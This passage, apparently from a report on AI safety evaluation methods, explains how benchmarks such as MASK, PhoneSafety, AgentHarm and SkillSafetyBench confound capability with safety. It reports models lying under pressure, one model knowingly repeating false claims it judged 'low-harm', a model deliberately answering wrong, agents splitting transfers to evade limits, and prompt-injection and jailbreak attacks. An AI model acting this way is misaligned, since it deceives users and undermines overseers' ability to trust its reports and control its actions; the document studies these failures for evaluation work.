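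For a safety comparison, the evaluator should use the prepared models only to find a match and then run the safety test on the models as released, because preparation can also change safety. Fine-tuning on science questions cut harmful responses from 27.01% to 14.15% for Qwen3-4B and from 5.11% to 3.62% for Llama-3.1-8B, and neither developer released those fine-tuned versions. When the released versions are compared, the Qwen model looks less safe than a Llama model of similar potential. One reason for caution is that Llama Guard was built from the same pretrained model as Llama-3.1-8B and might favor that model's style of answer.

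Evaluators also have a reason to match on unprepared scores. If a model does badly on a multiple-choice safety test because it is unfamiliar with the format, matching on unprepared multiple-choice scores removes that disadvantage, while matching on prepared scores leaves it in. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend direct testing to measure how a model performs as released. Where possible, evaluators should try both kinds of match and check whether the same model comes out safer.

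### When no good match exists

The most capable model has no equal to compare it with. On HearsayBench, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 4.17 for usable advice and no other model reached 3.7. A developer can still compare its best model with an earlier version of it from before safety training. Outside evaluators rarely have access to that version, so they must extrapolate from weaker models or wait for a competitor to catch up, by which time people may have been using the model for months.

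Models with similar average scores can still differ widely in particular skills. With SafeRI, Qwen3.5-2B had a general average only 1.16 points higher than the original model's. But it scored 9.01 points higher on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, and 4.62 points lower on MM-Vet, which requires written answers. The two versions are therefore not closely matched for a safety test that also requires written answers.

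A pair can also match by luck. Suppose one developer's models have an average capability score of 70 and another's have an average of 50, and an evaluator picks one model from each that scored 60. The first model is unusually weak for its developer and the second unusually strong, so chance probably lowered one score and raised the other. If the scores have a reliability of 0.8 within each developer's models, the expected scores on a retest are

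70 − 0.8 × 10 = 62 and 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58.

The models that looked equal are really about 4 points apart. If each point of capability adds half a point of safety, the first developer gains a 2-point safety advantage unrelated to its safety work. With a reliability of 0.5, the gap would be 10 points and the false advantage 5. To guard against this, the evaluator can choose the pair using half the capability questions and check the match on the other half.

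The same kind of luck can affect before-and-after comparisons when researchers choose among several versions. Ma and colleagues kept the SafeRI adapter on for 4, 8 or 12 tokens at a time, which gave average general-ability scores of 65.00, 67.64 and 67.07. They chose 8, which scored best on both safety and general ability, and reported its results on the same benchmarks. The three training runs make a lucky random seed unlikely, but the 8-token setting may happen to suit these particular questions. Testing the original model and SafeRI on new benchmarks would show whether they are as close in capability as they appear.

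## Tests whose scoring separates skill from safety

Regression and matching both correct for capability after the test. They require other models for comparison and a good capability score, and regression also requires an assumption about how capability affects safety. An evaluator can instead design the scoring so that greater skill earns no points. This works even for the most capable model, which can't be matched because no other model is equally capable.

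Ren and colleagues prefer this kind of scoring to asking researchers to compare safety methods only on the same model. Researchers usually do that already in a few areas, such as detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. But once a benchmark is popular, developers are under pressure to raise their scores by any means, including building a more capable model. Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't prevent this, as the misuse of BBQ's reading-comprehension questions showed. Scoring that gives no credit for capability doesn't depend on developers following the rules.

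### Calibration without accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the answers in which it has 70% confidence. A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. For the answers a model chooses, it is

Brier score = average of (c − y)²,

where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the evaluator groups the answers by confidence and writes a for the share of right answers in each group, the score splits into two terms:

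Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a).

The first is the calibration term, and its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which shrinks as accuracy rises for a group where more than half the answers are right. It doesn't compare anything with the model's confidence.

Two invented models, Juniper and Linden, each have the same confidence in every answer they give:

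| | Juniper | Linden |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% | 70% |
| Right answers | 80% | 60% |
| Calibration term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Refinement term | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| RMS calibration error | 10 points | 10 points |

Both models are overconfident by 10 points, but Juniper has the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Removing all of Linden's overconfidence would improve its Brier score by only 0.01, while raising its accuracy to Juniper's and leaving it just as overconfident would improve the score by 0.08.

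Real models show the same pattern. On MMLU questions, Ren and colleagues found that chat models' Brier scores were 95.5% correlated with accuracy, while their RMS calibration errors were only 20.1% correlated with it. For base models, the figures were 98.6% and 2.5%. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing two calibration techniques on one model, but ranking different models by it is almost the same as ranking them by accuracy.

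RMS calibration error does not directly reward knowing the answer, but a model still needs to judge how likely it is to be right. A model can also trivially achieve zero calibration error by guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence every time, so evaluators should publish accuracy alongside calibration error.

Capability can also affect calibration error if a model's confidence doesn't vary with the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two models have 90% confidence in every answer on a very hard exam. One is right 10% of the time and the other 40%, so their calibration errors are 80 and 50 points, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The low correlation on MMLU may therefore not hold on harder tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages six safety tests, one of which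 measures miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The correlation with accuracy is worth rechecking on a test like that.

### Honesty without knowledge

A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is not being truthful, but it is being honest if it believes this and dishonest if it believes the capital is Canberra. TruthfulQA, whose scores follow capability closely, can't separate these two cases because it compares statements only with the facts.

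*The MASK Benchmark* compares statements with beliefs. The name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public and 500 are held back to detect overfitting. Each is built around a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, a task in which a false statement would serve some other goal. The task might be to write a press statement for a client whom the truth would embarrass.
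2. In separate conversations, ask about the same proposition three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two more questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. Use an AI judge to work out what each response claims about the proposition, then compare the claims with a program.

MASK counts a model's statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. The facts matter only for a separate accuracy score, which compares the belief with the truth. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Evasive answers don't count as lies, nor do cases where the model has no consistent belief. MASK's creators labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

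These are some of the results from 2025, in percentages:

| Model | Openly honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 |

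On MASK, accuracy had a rank correlation of 87.3% with training compute across 27 models, while honesty had a correlation of −59.9%. The honesty score therefore doesn't reward scale, but the negative correlation is partly an artifact, because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, had the highest honesty score even though it was openly honest less often than any other model.

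Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 30 of 100 propositions and lies about 12 of them, while a large model has beliefs about 90 and lies about 36. Their honesty scores are 88% and 64%, but each lies in 40% of the cases where it has a belief. MASK reports that the correlation between honesty and compute was weaker but still negative when cases without a belief were excluded. The correlation disappeared when the scoring also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. These results are good evidence that scale had not made models more honest, but weaker evidence that it had made them less honest.

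MASK removes factual knowledge from the score, but a model can still look honest because it lacks stable beliefs, misunderstands the scenario or cannot give a clear answer. Evaluators who compare large and small models should therefore use the version of the score that leaves out cases where the model has no belief.

### How newer models score on MASK

MASK scores from different studies aren't always comparable, because some count only openly honest answers while others count everything except lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) reports a score of 20.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the original MASK results, that model was openly honest in 18.8% of cases and avoided lying in 76.5%, so the paper's score is evidently closer to the first measure. Steering the model, which means adjusting its internal activations while it writes, raised the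 score to 38.0. Steering doesn't teach the model new facts, so greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the gain.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The starting score is close to the original results, in which the model avoided lying in 55.1% of cases. If both figures use the same measure, the model could have gained points by becoming more evasive as well as more honest.

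Some of the models tested in 2026 do much better than those from 2025. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for the coding model it is about. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, lists 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Later Claude models have not kept improving in honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, shows that the model lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models in the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower honesty rate for that model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos 5.1 outperformed its predecessor, Mythos 5, on most capability tests.

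Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that asked for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Mythos 5.1 recognized in its reasoning that the claims were false but went along with them because it judged them "low-harm". A test of factual knowledge would not have shown this problem. On one such test, Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as Mythos 5 and better than every other Claude model.

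However, MASK tests only for explicit falsehoods under pressure, not for misleading omissions. Anthropic's automated behavioral audit found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models in other ways, such as less often claiming to have finished a task when it had not.

MASK also does not measure how good a model is at deceiving people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game by hiding that they were the impostor. It found no statistically significant relationship, though 12 models are too few to rule one out.

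*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent study, covers seven newer models from several developers. Accuracy still rises with compute, and most of the seven fit the earlier trend of lower honesty at larger scale. But two are much more honest than the trend predicts and are also among the most accurate. Training choices could plausibly explain this, though compute estimates for closed models are uncertain.

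According to the replication, a public implementation of MASK checked beliefs more strictly than the original did, an error its maintainer has since fixed. A stricter check finds a consistent belief in fewer cases. Cases without one can't count as lies, so the stricter check can raise a model's honesty score even if the model behaves the same.

### When the belief or the intent is unclear

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) questions whether a contradiction between two conversations is always a lie. In one MASK example, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House that holds classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but added novel-like descriptions of the agent's posture and expression. MASK would count this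 as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction, in which case it wasn't lying to the user.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see the MASK prompts in real use. The larger, newer models generally rated most of them implausible, and much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The questions may have made the models more likely to doubt the prompts, so the results don't show how the models would have judged them without being asked.

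*The MASK Benchmark* partly addresses the possibility that a model is playing a role rather than lying. It excludes obviously fictional scenarios, and it reports a follow-up test in which GPT-4o was asked, outside its role, whether it had lied in the answers it gave under pressure. GPT-4o's responses matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could tell its statements were false, but it doesn't establish that the model meant to deceive anyone, because a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that its statements were false.

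Role-play can confound honesty scores with capability because recognizing an artificial scenario is itself a skill. If more capable models more often recognize the scenarios as fiction and play along, their honesty scores will fall even if they are no less honest with real users. If they instead suspect that their honesty is being tested and behave well, their scores will rise.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, a test that compared its answer with what it says in an ordinary conversation would count a sincere error as a lie. MASK excludes prompts that claim to present new evidence, to try to avoid this problem.

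The hardest case is a model that also lies when asked what it believes. If it gives the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK scores it as honest but mistaken, and its lower accuracy score looks like ignorance. Asking several questions may expose inconsistent lies, but a more capable model is probably better at lying consistently. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model may not reveal its beliefs if it is keeping up a lie.

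MASK's belief questions give a model no obvious reason to lie, so the benchmark is much more useful for detecting lies that a particular prompt provokes than lies that a model tells everywhere. An evaluator can look for lies told everywhere by checking whether a model relies on a fact that it claims not to know. If it denies knowing the capital of France but gives correct directions to Paris when a task requires traveling to the capital, it probably knows the answer.

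### Harmful requests with harmless lookalikes

A model can get full marks on some tests by always doing the same thing, such as refusing every request. In one agent test from Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 5, the model has to find out why a computing job is failing, and confusing evidence suggests taking a healthy machine out of service. The correct decision in every problem is to leave the machine alone. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, but Anthropic attributes this to greater hesitancy, not a more thorough investigation. Adding problems in which the machine is faulty would remove the advantage of never acting.

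A paired test applies the same idea to refusals. For each harmful request, it includes a harmless one that looks similar, such as how to get into a neighbor's locked house and how to get into one's own. A simple score is

selectivity = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A model that refuses everything scores 100 − 100, or 0. A model that refuses nothing also scores 0, and one that refuses at random would score about 0. The same reasoning applies to the program that labels every R-Judge record "unsafe".

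Two models can have the same selectivity but differ in strictness. If an invented model, Rowan, refuses 95% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones, while another, Spruce, refuses 75% and 25%, both have a selectivity of 50. Rowan is stricter, though, and a particular company might need that. Evaluators should therefore publish both refusal rates alongside the score. Anthropic reports results for harmful and harmless requests separately. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

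A model can do well on a test of harmful requests alone by refusing everything, which takes no skill. Pairing those requests with harmless ones removes that advantage, but the model must then understand the requests well enough to tell them apart, and recognizing that an alarming question is harmless may take a lot of skill. Scores on a paired test can therefore correlate more strongly with capability than scores on a test of harmful requests alone.

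One solution, which borrows a step from MASK, is to ask the model separately which of the two requests is harmful and score only the pairs it classifies correctly. If the model still helps with the harmful request, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. But a weak model may classify only the easiest pairs correctly, so different models would be scored on different questions. Using only pairs that every model classifies correctly makes the comparison fairer but discards many of the harder cases.

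BBQ is also a paired test. A model that always answers that there isn't enough information gets every ambiguous question right, but it gets every question wrong when the answer is in the text. A developer removes this safeguard by reporting only one half of the results, as Google DeepMind did. A benchmark can make such selective reporting harder by giving a point only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly, so that a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

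### Hazardous knowledge alongside general knowledge

Researchers use the WMDP questions to test methods that suppress hazardous knowledge. Used alone, they reward any loss of knowledge, including knowledge that nobody considers dangerous. The usual remedy is to test general knowledge as well, for example with MMLU. On both tests, a model that knows nothing can get about 25% by guessing among four options. Here are two invented removal methods applied to the same model:

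| Version | Hazardous questions correct | General questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% |
| After method A | 30% | 74% |
| After method B | 28% | 45% |

The original model scores 45 points above guessing on the hazardous questions and 50 on the general ones. Method A removes 40 of the 45 points (89%) and 1 of the 50 (2%). Method B would rank higher on WMDP alone because it removes 93% of the hazardous knowledge, but it also removes 60% of the general knowledge.

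This design avoids crediting a method for general damage to the model, but it still depends on the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. If a method made the model unable to choose a letter, both scores would fall even if the model kept all its knowledge.

A broad average can also hide damage to subjects closely related to the hazardous one. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If a method reduced accuracy on five biology-related subjects from 75% to chance, the equally weighted average would fall by only 4.4 points. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy on harmless biology separately, especially if biologists will use the model.

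Even a selective drop in the hazardous score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Smith and colleagues describe a test that takes a WMDP question and adds that a correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, then wrote that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Such a model might correctly answer the same question if the user didn't mention a weapon.

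## Harmless outcomes that come from inability

An agent may score better on a safety test because it lacks skill, even if the test gives no credit for skill. The phone agent, for example, avoided an unauthorized payment only because it tapped on something irrelevant.

To do harm, an agent has to try something harmful and succeed:

harm rate = share of cases in which it tries × share of those tries that succeed.

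Suppose a weak agent, Cypress, tries something harmful in 50% of risky cases but succeeds in only 10% of those, so its harm rate is 5%. Walnut, a stronger agent, tries in 8% of cases and succeeds in 90% of those, so its harm rate is 7.2%. Cypress looks slightly safer, although it is about six times as likely to try. If Cypress became as competent as Walnut but still tried as often, its harm rate would rise to 45%.

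Harmful and harmless tasks require much the same skills, such as reading a screen, finding the right button and recovering from mistakes. Developers work to improve these skills, so safety that comes from lacking them should disappear as models improve. A more competent model may also get better at noticing danger, and then it would attempt harmful tasks less often. But the harm rate alone doesn't show whether an agent rarely attempts harmful tasks or rarely succeeds at them.

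### Three outcomes at a risky moment

Tang and colleagues built the PhoneSafety test to separate safe choices from failures to act. They recorded annotators carrying out tasks on real Android phones, using more than 130 Chinese apps, and selected 700 moments when the next action could cross a safety boundary. At each moment, the agent receives the user's instruction, the recent steps, the current screen and a rule about what it may do without asking, then proposes one action.

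Each moment has a safe reference action and an unsafe one. On a deceptive popup, for example, tapping the real close button is safe and tapping the decoy is unsafe. An action that matches neither counts as doing nothing useful, such as leaving the page, scrolling when the agent needs to press a button, or producing a command that the phone can't execute.

The moments cover five situations: refusing harmful instructions (195 cases), asking for confirmation (221), staying within what the user authorized (170), avoiding deceptive screens (78) and denying unnecessary permissions (36). The main results exclude 16 cases that a program couldn't score. In this table, general performance is the success rate on a separate set of 7,168 ordinary phone steps, and the harmless column combines safe and useless actions. All figures in the table are percentages.

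| Agent | General performance | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 89.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 92.1 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 65.2 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 75.4 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 71.5 |
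| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 90.5 |

AutoGLM 9B is the second-safest agent when judged by harm alone, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But AutoGLM chose the safe action in only 19.0% of cases and did nothing useful in 71.5%, while Gemini chose the safe action in 62.0%. When AutoGLM did take a relevant action, it was unsafe a third of the time, compared with about a seventh for Gemini. If AutoGLM acted as often as Gemini and a third of those actions were still unsafe, its unsafe rate would rise from 9.5% to about 24%.

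Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on the general test, yet MobileAgent took the unsafe action more than four times as often. Claude's general score is slightly inflated because Tang and colleagues accepted less accurate taps from it to compensate for a consistent offset in its coordinates. Even so, a difference in ordinary phone skills is unlikely to explain such a large gap in unsafe actions.

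### Whether doing nothing useful reflects inability

An action that matches neither reference could be a sign of weakness or a sensible choice that the researchers hadn't anticipated. In one of several checks, they found that general performance across the eight agents had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with the share of cases in which an agent took any relevant action. Without AutoGLM, by far the weakest agent, the correlation is still 0.79.

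An experiment by Tang and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They removed the screenshots from 200 cases and reran five models, including GPT-5.5. Without screenshots, the average share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, while unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. The average harmless rate therefore rose from 87.0% to 95.9%, but the agents had not become more careful, because safe actions also fell, from about 52% to 19%.

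The researchers also looked for sensible actions that the scoring had missed. In 98 of the 2,390 useless outputs, the agent had asked the user for help when the safe reference was something more specific, such as tapping a particular button. Counting all 98 as safe raised each agent's safe rate by at most 4.8 points and did not change the ranking. The check covered only this kind of action, so the scoring may have missed other sensible ones.

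But the third outcome depends on how the evaluator words the agents' instructions as well as on the models' ability. When the researchers changed the instructions to require confirmation less often, the share of useless actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5% for Gemini and fell from 37.7% to 34.5% for GPT-5.5, even though the models were the same.

### Conditional safety and self-selected cases

An evaluator can remove the credit for useless actions by calculating conditional safety, the share of safe choices among only the cases in which the agent took a relevant action:

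conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions).

Gemini took 424 safe actions and 71 unsafe ones, so its conditional safety is 85.7%. AutoGLM took 130 safe actions and 65 unsafe ones, which gives 66.7%. This reverses their ranking on harmlessness, but each agent in effect selects its own test cases, because only the cases where it managed to act are counted.

Suppose two agents, Aspen and Yew, face 100 cases. In the 50 easy cases, a clear warning points to the safe choice. In the 50 hard ones, the danger is hard to spot on a crowded screen. Yew is competent enough to act in all of them. Aspen mostly manages to act in the easy ones.

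| | Aspen: safe choices among relevant actions | Yew: safe choices among relevant actions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 36 of 40 (90%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Hard cases | 2 of 5 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All cases | 38 of 45 (84%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Yew chooses better in both easy and hard cases, but Aspen has the higher conditional safety because nearly all its actions were in easy cases. Giving the easy and hard groups equal weight corrects this, yielding 65% for Aspen and 78% for Yew. However, the correction relies on just five hard cases for Aspen, and it works only if the evaluator knows which cases are hard.

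In a similar comparison from PhoneSafety, AutoGLM's conditional safety of 66.7% is higher than Kimi 2.5's 60.3%. But 80 of AutoGLM's 195 relevant actions were in the confirmation cases, and all 80 were safe. On harmful instructions, 33% of AutoGLM's relevant actions were safe, compared with 41% of Kimi's.

The scoring helps explain AutoGLM's perfect record on confirmation. Asking the user generally counts as safe without the agent having to locate anything on the screen, whereas an unsafe tap counts only if it lands near the right button. An agent with poor aim can therefore be scored as safe in these cases but will rarely be scored as unsafe. An evaluator can require similar skill for both choices by using cases in which the safe and unsafe actions are taps on different parts of the screen. Tang and colleagues report results for 102 such cases. AutoGLM hit neither target in any of them,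 so it has no conditional safety score there. MobileAgent scored 80.0% on these cases and 31.4% across all cases, which shows how much this measure depends on the mix of situations.

This also weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that capability does not reliably predict safe choices. Tang and colleagues concluded this after finding a correlation of only 0.239 between general performance and conditional safety. Without AutoGLM, the correlation is 0.71. Seven agents are too few to establish a strong correlation, but the weak one depends on including AutoGLM, whose conditional safety is the hardest to interpret. The contrast between Claude and MobileAgent is better evidence that a more capable agent does not always make safer choices.

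Conditioning can also leave very few cases. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B behaved harmfully in all 23 cases in which it called a tool after a harmful request, but the 95% interval extends down to 85.7%.

Evaluators should therefore publish the share of cases in which each agent acted and, where possible, compare agents on cases in which both did. They can also report the range of safe shares each agent could have had if it had taken a relevant action in every case. AutoGLM's range is 19.0%, if all the additional actions were unsafe, to 90.5%, if all were safe. Gemini's is 62.0% to 89.6%. The ranges overlap, so ranking the two on how safely they would behave if able to act requires an assumption about the missing cases.

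### Counting attempts as well as effects

Another remedy is to record what an agent tries to do, even if it fails or something stops it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. One version of the simulation blocked forbidden transfers and recorded the attempts, while the other let them go through.

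On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, and completed a forbidden transfer in 41% of cases when the software allowed them. An evaluator who counted only completed violations would have recorded half the rate of attempts. When the model had no tools and could only give advice, it never recommended breaking the rules.

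The two percentages come from separate runs, and the model may have behaved differently in the two versions, so they don't show that half of the attempts failed. In an example from the study, the model tried to send $2,000 at once where the software blocked the transfer, but made two transfers of $1,000 where the software did not.

An attempt also doesn't always mean that a model is willing to break the rules. A model that gets the arithmetic wrong might exceed the limit by accident, and a more capable model would make that mistake less often. Conversely, an agent may be too weak to make a recognizable attempt. AutoGLM often failed to make one, so counting attempted taps on the payment button would still have made it look careful.

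### Scoring refusals apart from failures

An evaluator can check whether an agent refused a harmful task it left unfinished, but the main score in *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) does not separate refusal from failure. The benchmark gives partial credit for separate parts of a harmful task. In one task, the agent has to find someone who makes fake passports and email an order. It earns points for using the right tools in the right order, writing to the correct address and asking for the right thing. An agent that tries and gets everything wrong scores zero, the same as one that refuses. An evaluator who treats a low harm score as safe would therefore count the failed attempt as safe behavior.

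This design suits what Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted to know, which was whether a jailbreak would give an attacker a competent agent. Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing but also make it incoherent. They note that, within a model family, more capable models score higher if they don't refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, was more likely than GPT-4o to invent details that a tool needed and less able to recover from the resulting errors.

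They also supply what an evaluator needs to separate the two explanations. They report refusal rates and the average score on tasks that the agent did not refuse, and every harmful task has a harmless twin that uses similar skills. If refused tasks earn no points,

harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × average score on tasks not refused.

Under a jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 13.6% of the harmful tasks and scored 84.2% on the rest, which gives the reported harm score of 72.7%. It scored 89.9% on the harmless versions of the tasks that it didn't refuse, so the jailbreak left most of its competence intact.

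Suppose one agent never refuses but completes only 20% of tasks, harmful or harmless, while another refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes everything else. Both have a harm score of 20%. On harmless versions of the same tasks, the first scores 20% and the second 100%, which shows that only the second has a low harm score because it refuses.

*SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents that operate websites, uses refusals in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the harmful tasks, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other agents. Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused, so most of the harmful tasks it left unfinished were ones it tried and failed to complete. Evaluators also have to watch for the reverse mistake, where an AI judge labels an incoherent answer unsafe.

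Some researchers combine harmful and harmless tasks into one number. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of the score on harmless tasks and 100% minus the harm score. The two invented agents would get 32% and 89%, so the incompetent one no longer looks safe. But the combined number also rewards skill. A third agent that is as willing to do harm as the one with 89%, also refusing 80% of harmful tasks, would get 64% if it completed only half of whatever it attempted.

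### Attacks on tasks that the agent completes

Evaluators can also measure how often attacks succeed when the agent is competent enough to do its job. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use "skills," packages of instructions and files for particular kinds of work. The user's request is harmless, but an attacker has tampered with the skill or the files around it. A successful attack might lead an agent to include a stored password in a web page it is building.

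Jin and colleagues ran 155 such cases and also calculated the attack success rate among only the tasks that the agent fully completed. With OpenAI's Codex software running two different models, the order reverses:

| Model running in Codex | Attack success, all 155 cases | Tasks completed | Attack success, completed tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 27 | 12 of 27 (44.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 66 | 23 of 66 (34.8%) |

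MiniMax looks safer across all cases but less safe when only the tasks it completed are counted. This reversal is weak evidence about the models because the 95% intervals for the two conditional rates overlap, at roughly 28% to 63% and 24% to 47%. The models also completed different sets of tasks, so this comparison has the same selection problem as conditional safety.

Counting only completed tasks also leaves out real harm, since a leaked password does just as much damage when the rest of the web page is broken. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 65 cases, and 42 of these were in tasks it did not fully complete.

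An attack can also stop an agent from completing its task. On 60 of the cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. Selecting only completed tasks therefore filters the results by an outcome the attack has changed, much like adjusting for capability after a safety method has altered it. It would be fairer to select tasks that both models complete in separate runs without an attack, then count every attack on those tasks, whether or not the agent finishes.

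### More reasoning, fewer failed attempts

A model can lose this kind of safety without any further training. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026), Sun and Zhang gave coding agents control of a simulated robot arm. Some of the 36 tasks were openly malicious, such as writing a prohibited slogan. Others were harmless requests that the scene made dangerous, such as wiping an exposed memory module with a wet cloth. A third group hid an attacker's instructions in emails or other material that the agent had to read.

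Human annotators sorted the results into successful attacks, refusals and failed attempts. A warning to the user before any harm also counted as a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Attack success | Refusals | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.22% | 0% | 27.78% |
| Medium | 75.00% | 0% | 25.00% |
| High | 94.29% | 0% | 5.71% |

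The model never refused at any level of reasoning effort, so every harmless outcome was a failed attempt and its conditional safety was 0% throughout. With more reasoning, it failed less often, and attack success on the openly malicious tasks rose from 50% to 100%. An evaluator who counted only harmful outcomes would therefore see the model as considerably safer at low effort.

The sample is small, and going from low to medium effort added only one success. The rise at high effort was larger, from 26 of 36 tasks to 33 of 35. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real arm, and the agent caused the harmful outcome in all five.

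With the shopping agents, more reasoning had the opposite effect and made GPT-5.6-Sol better at resisting manipulation. Extra reasoning can help a model recognize a danger or carry out a dangerous task, and these robot tasks show only the second effect. A safety result from low effort therefore shouldn't be applied to the same model at high effort without another test.

### A judgment of low risk that rests on limited capability

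Inability is sometimes a legitimate reason to consider a model safe for now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One central claim was that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities," which a model would need to do serious damage unnoticed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the evaluation group METR, examined that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's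 internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

In terms of the harm-rate formula, METR judged that an attempt at catastrophe would probably fail, but did not establish how likely the models were to make one. Someone deciding in July whether to keep using the models could reasonably rely on this judgment, because it addresses how safe they were in use at the time. It doesn't show what Anthropic's safety methods had added, so the company could not cite the low risk as proof that its alignment training works. It also doesn't show that a more capable model with the same training would be safe.

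Such a judgment no longer applies once the limits it depends on are gone. The release of a more capable model is the obvious case, and Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument. Better tools, more reasoning or weaker monitoring could also make an old judgment unreliable, even if the model is the same. A new capability test can renew the judgment only if it shows that the model still lacks the relevant abilities. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it looked at how far the model might speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment, so the results couldn't replace evidence about what the model would try to do.

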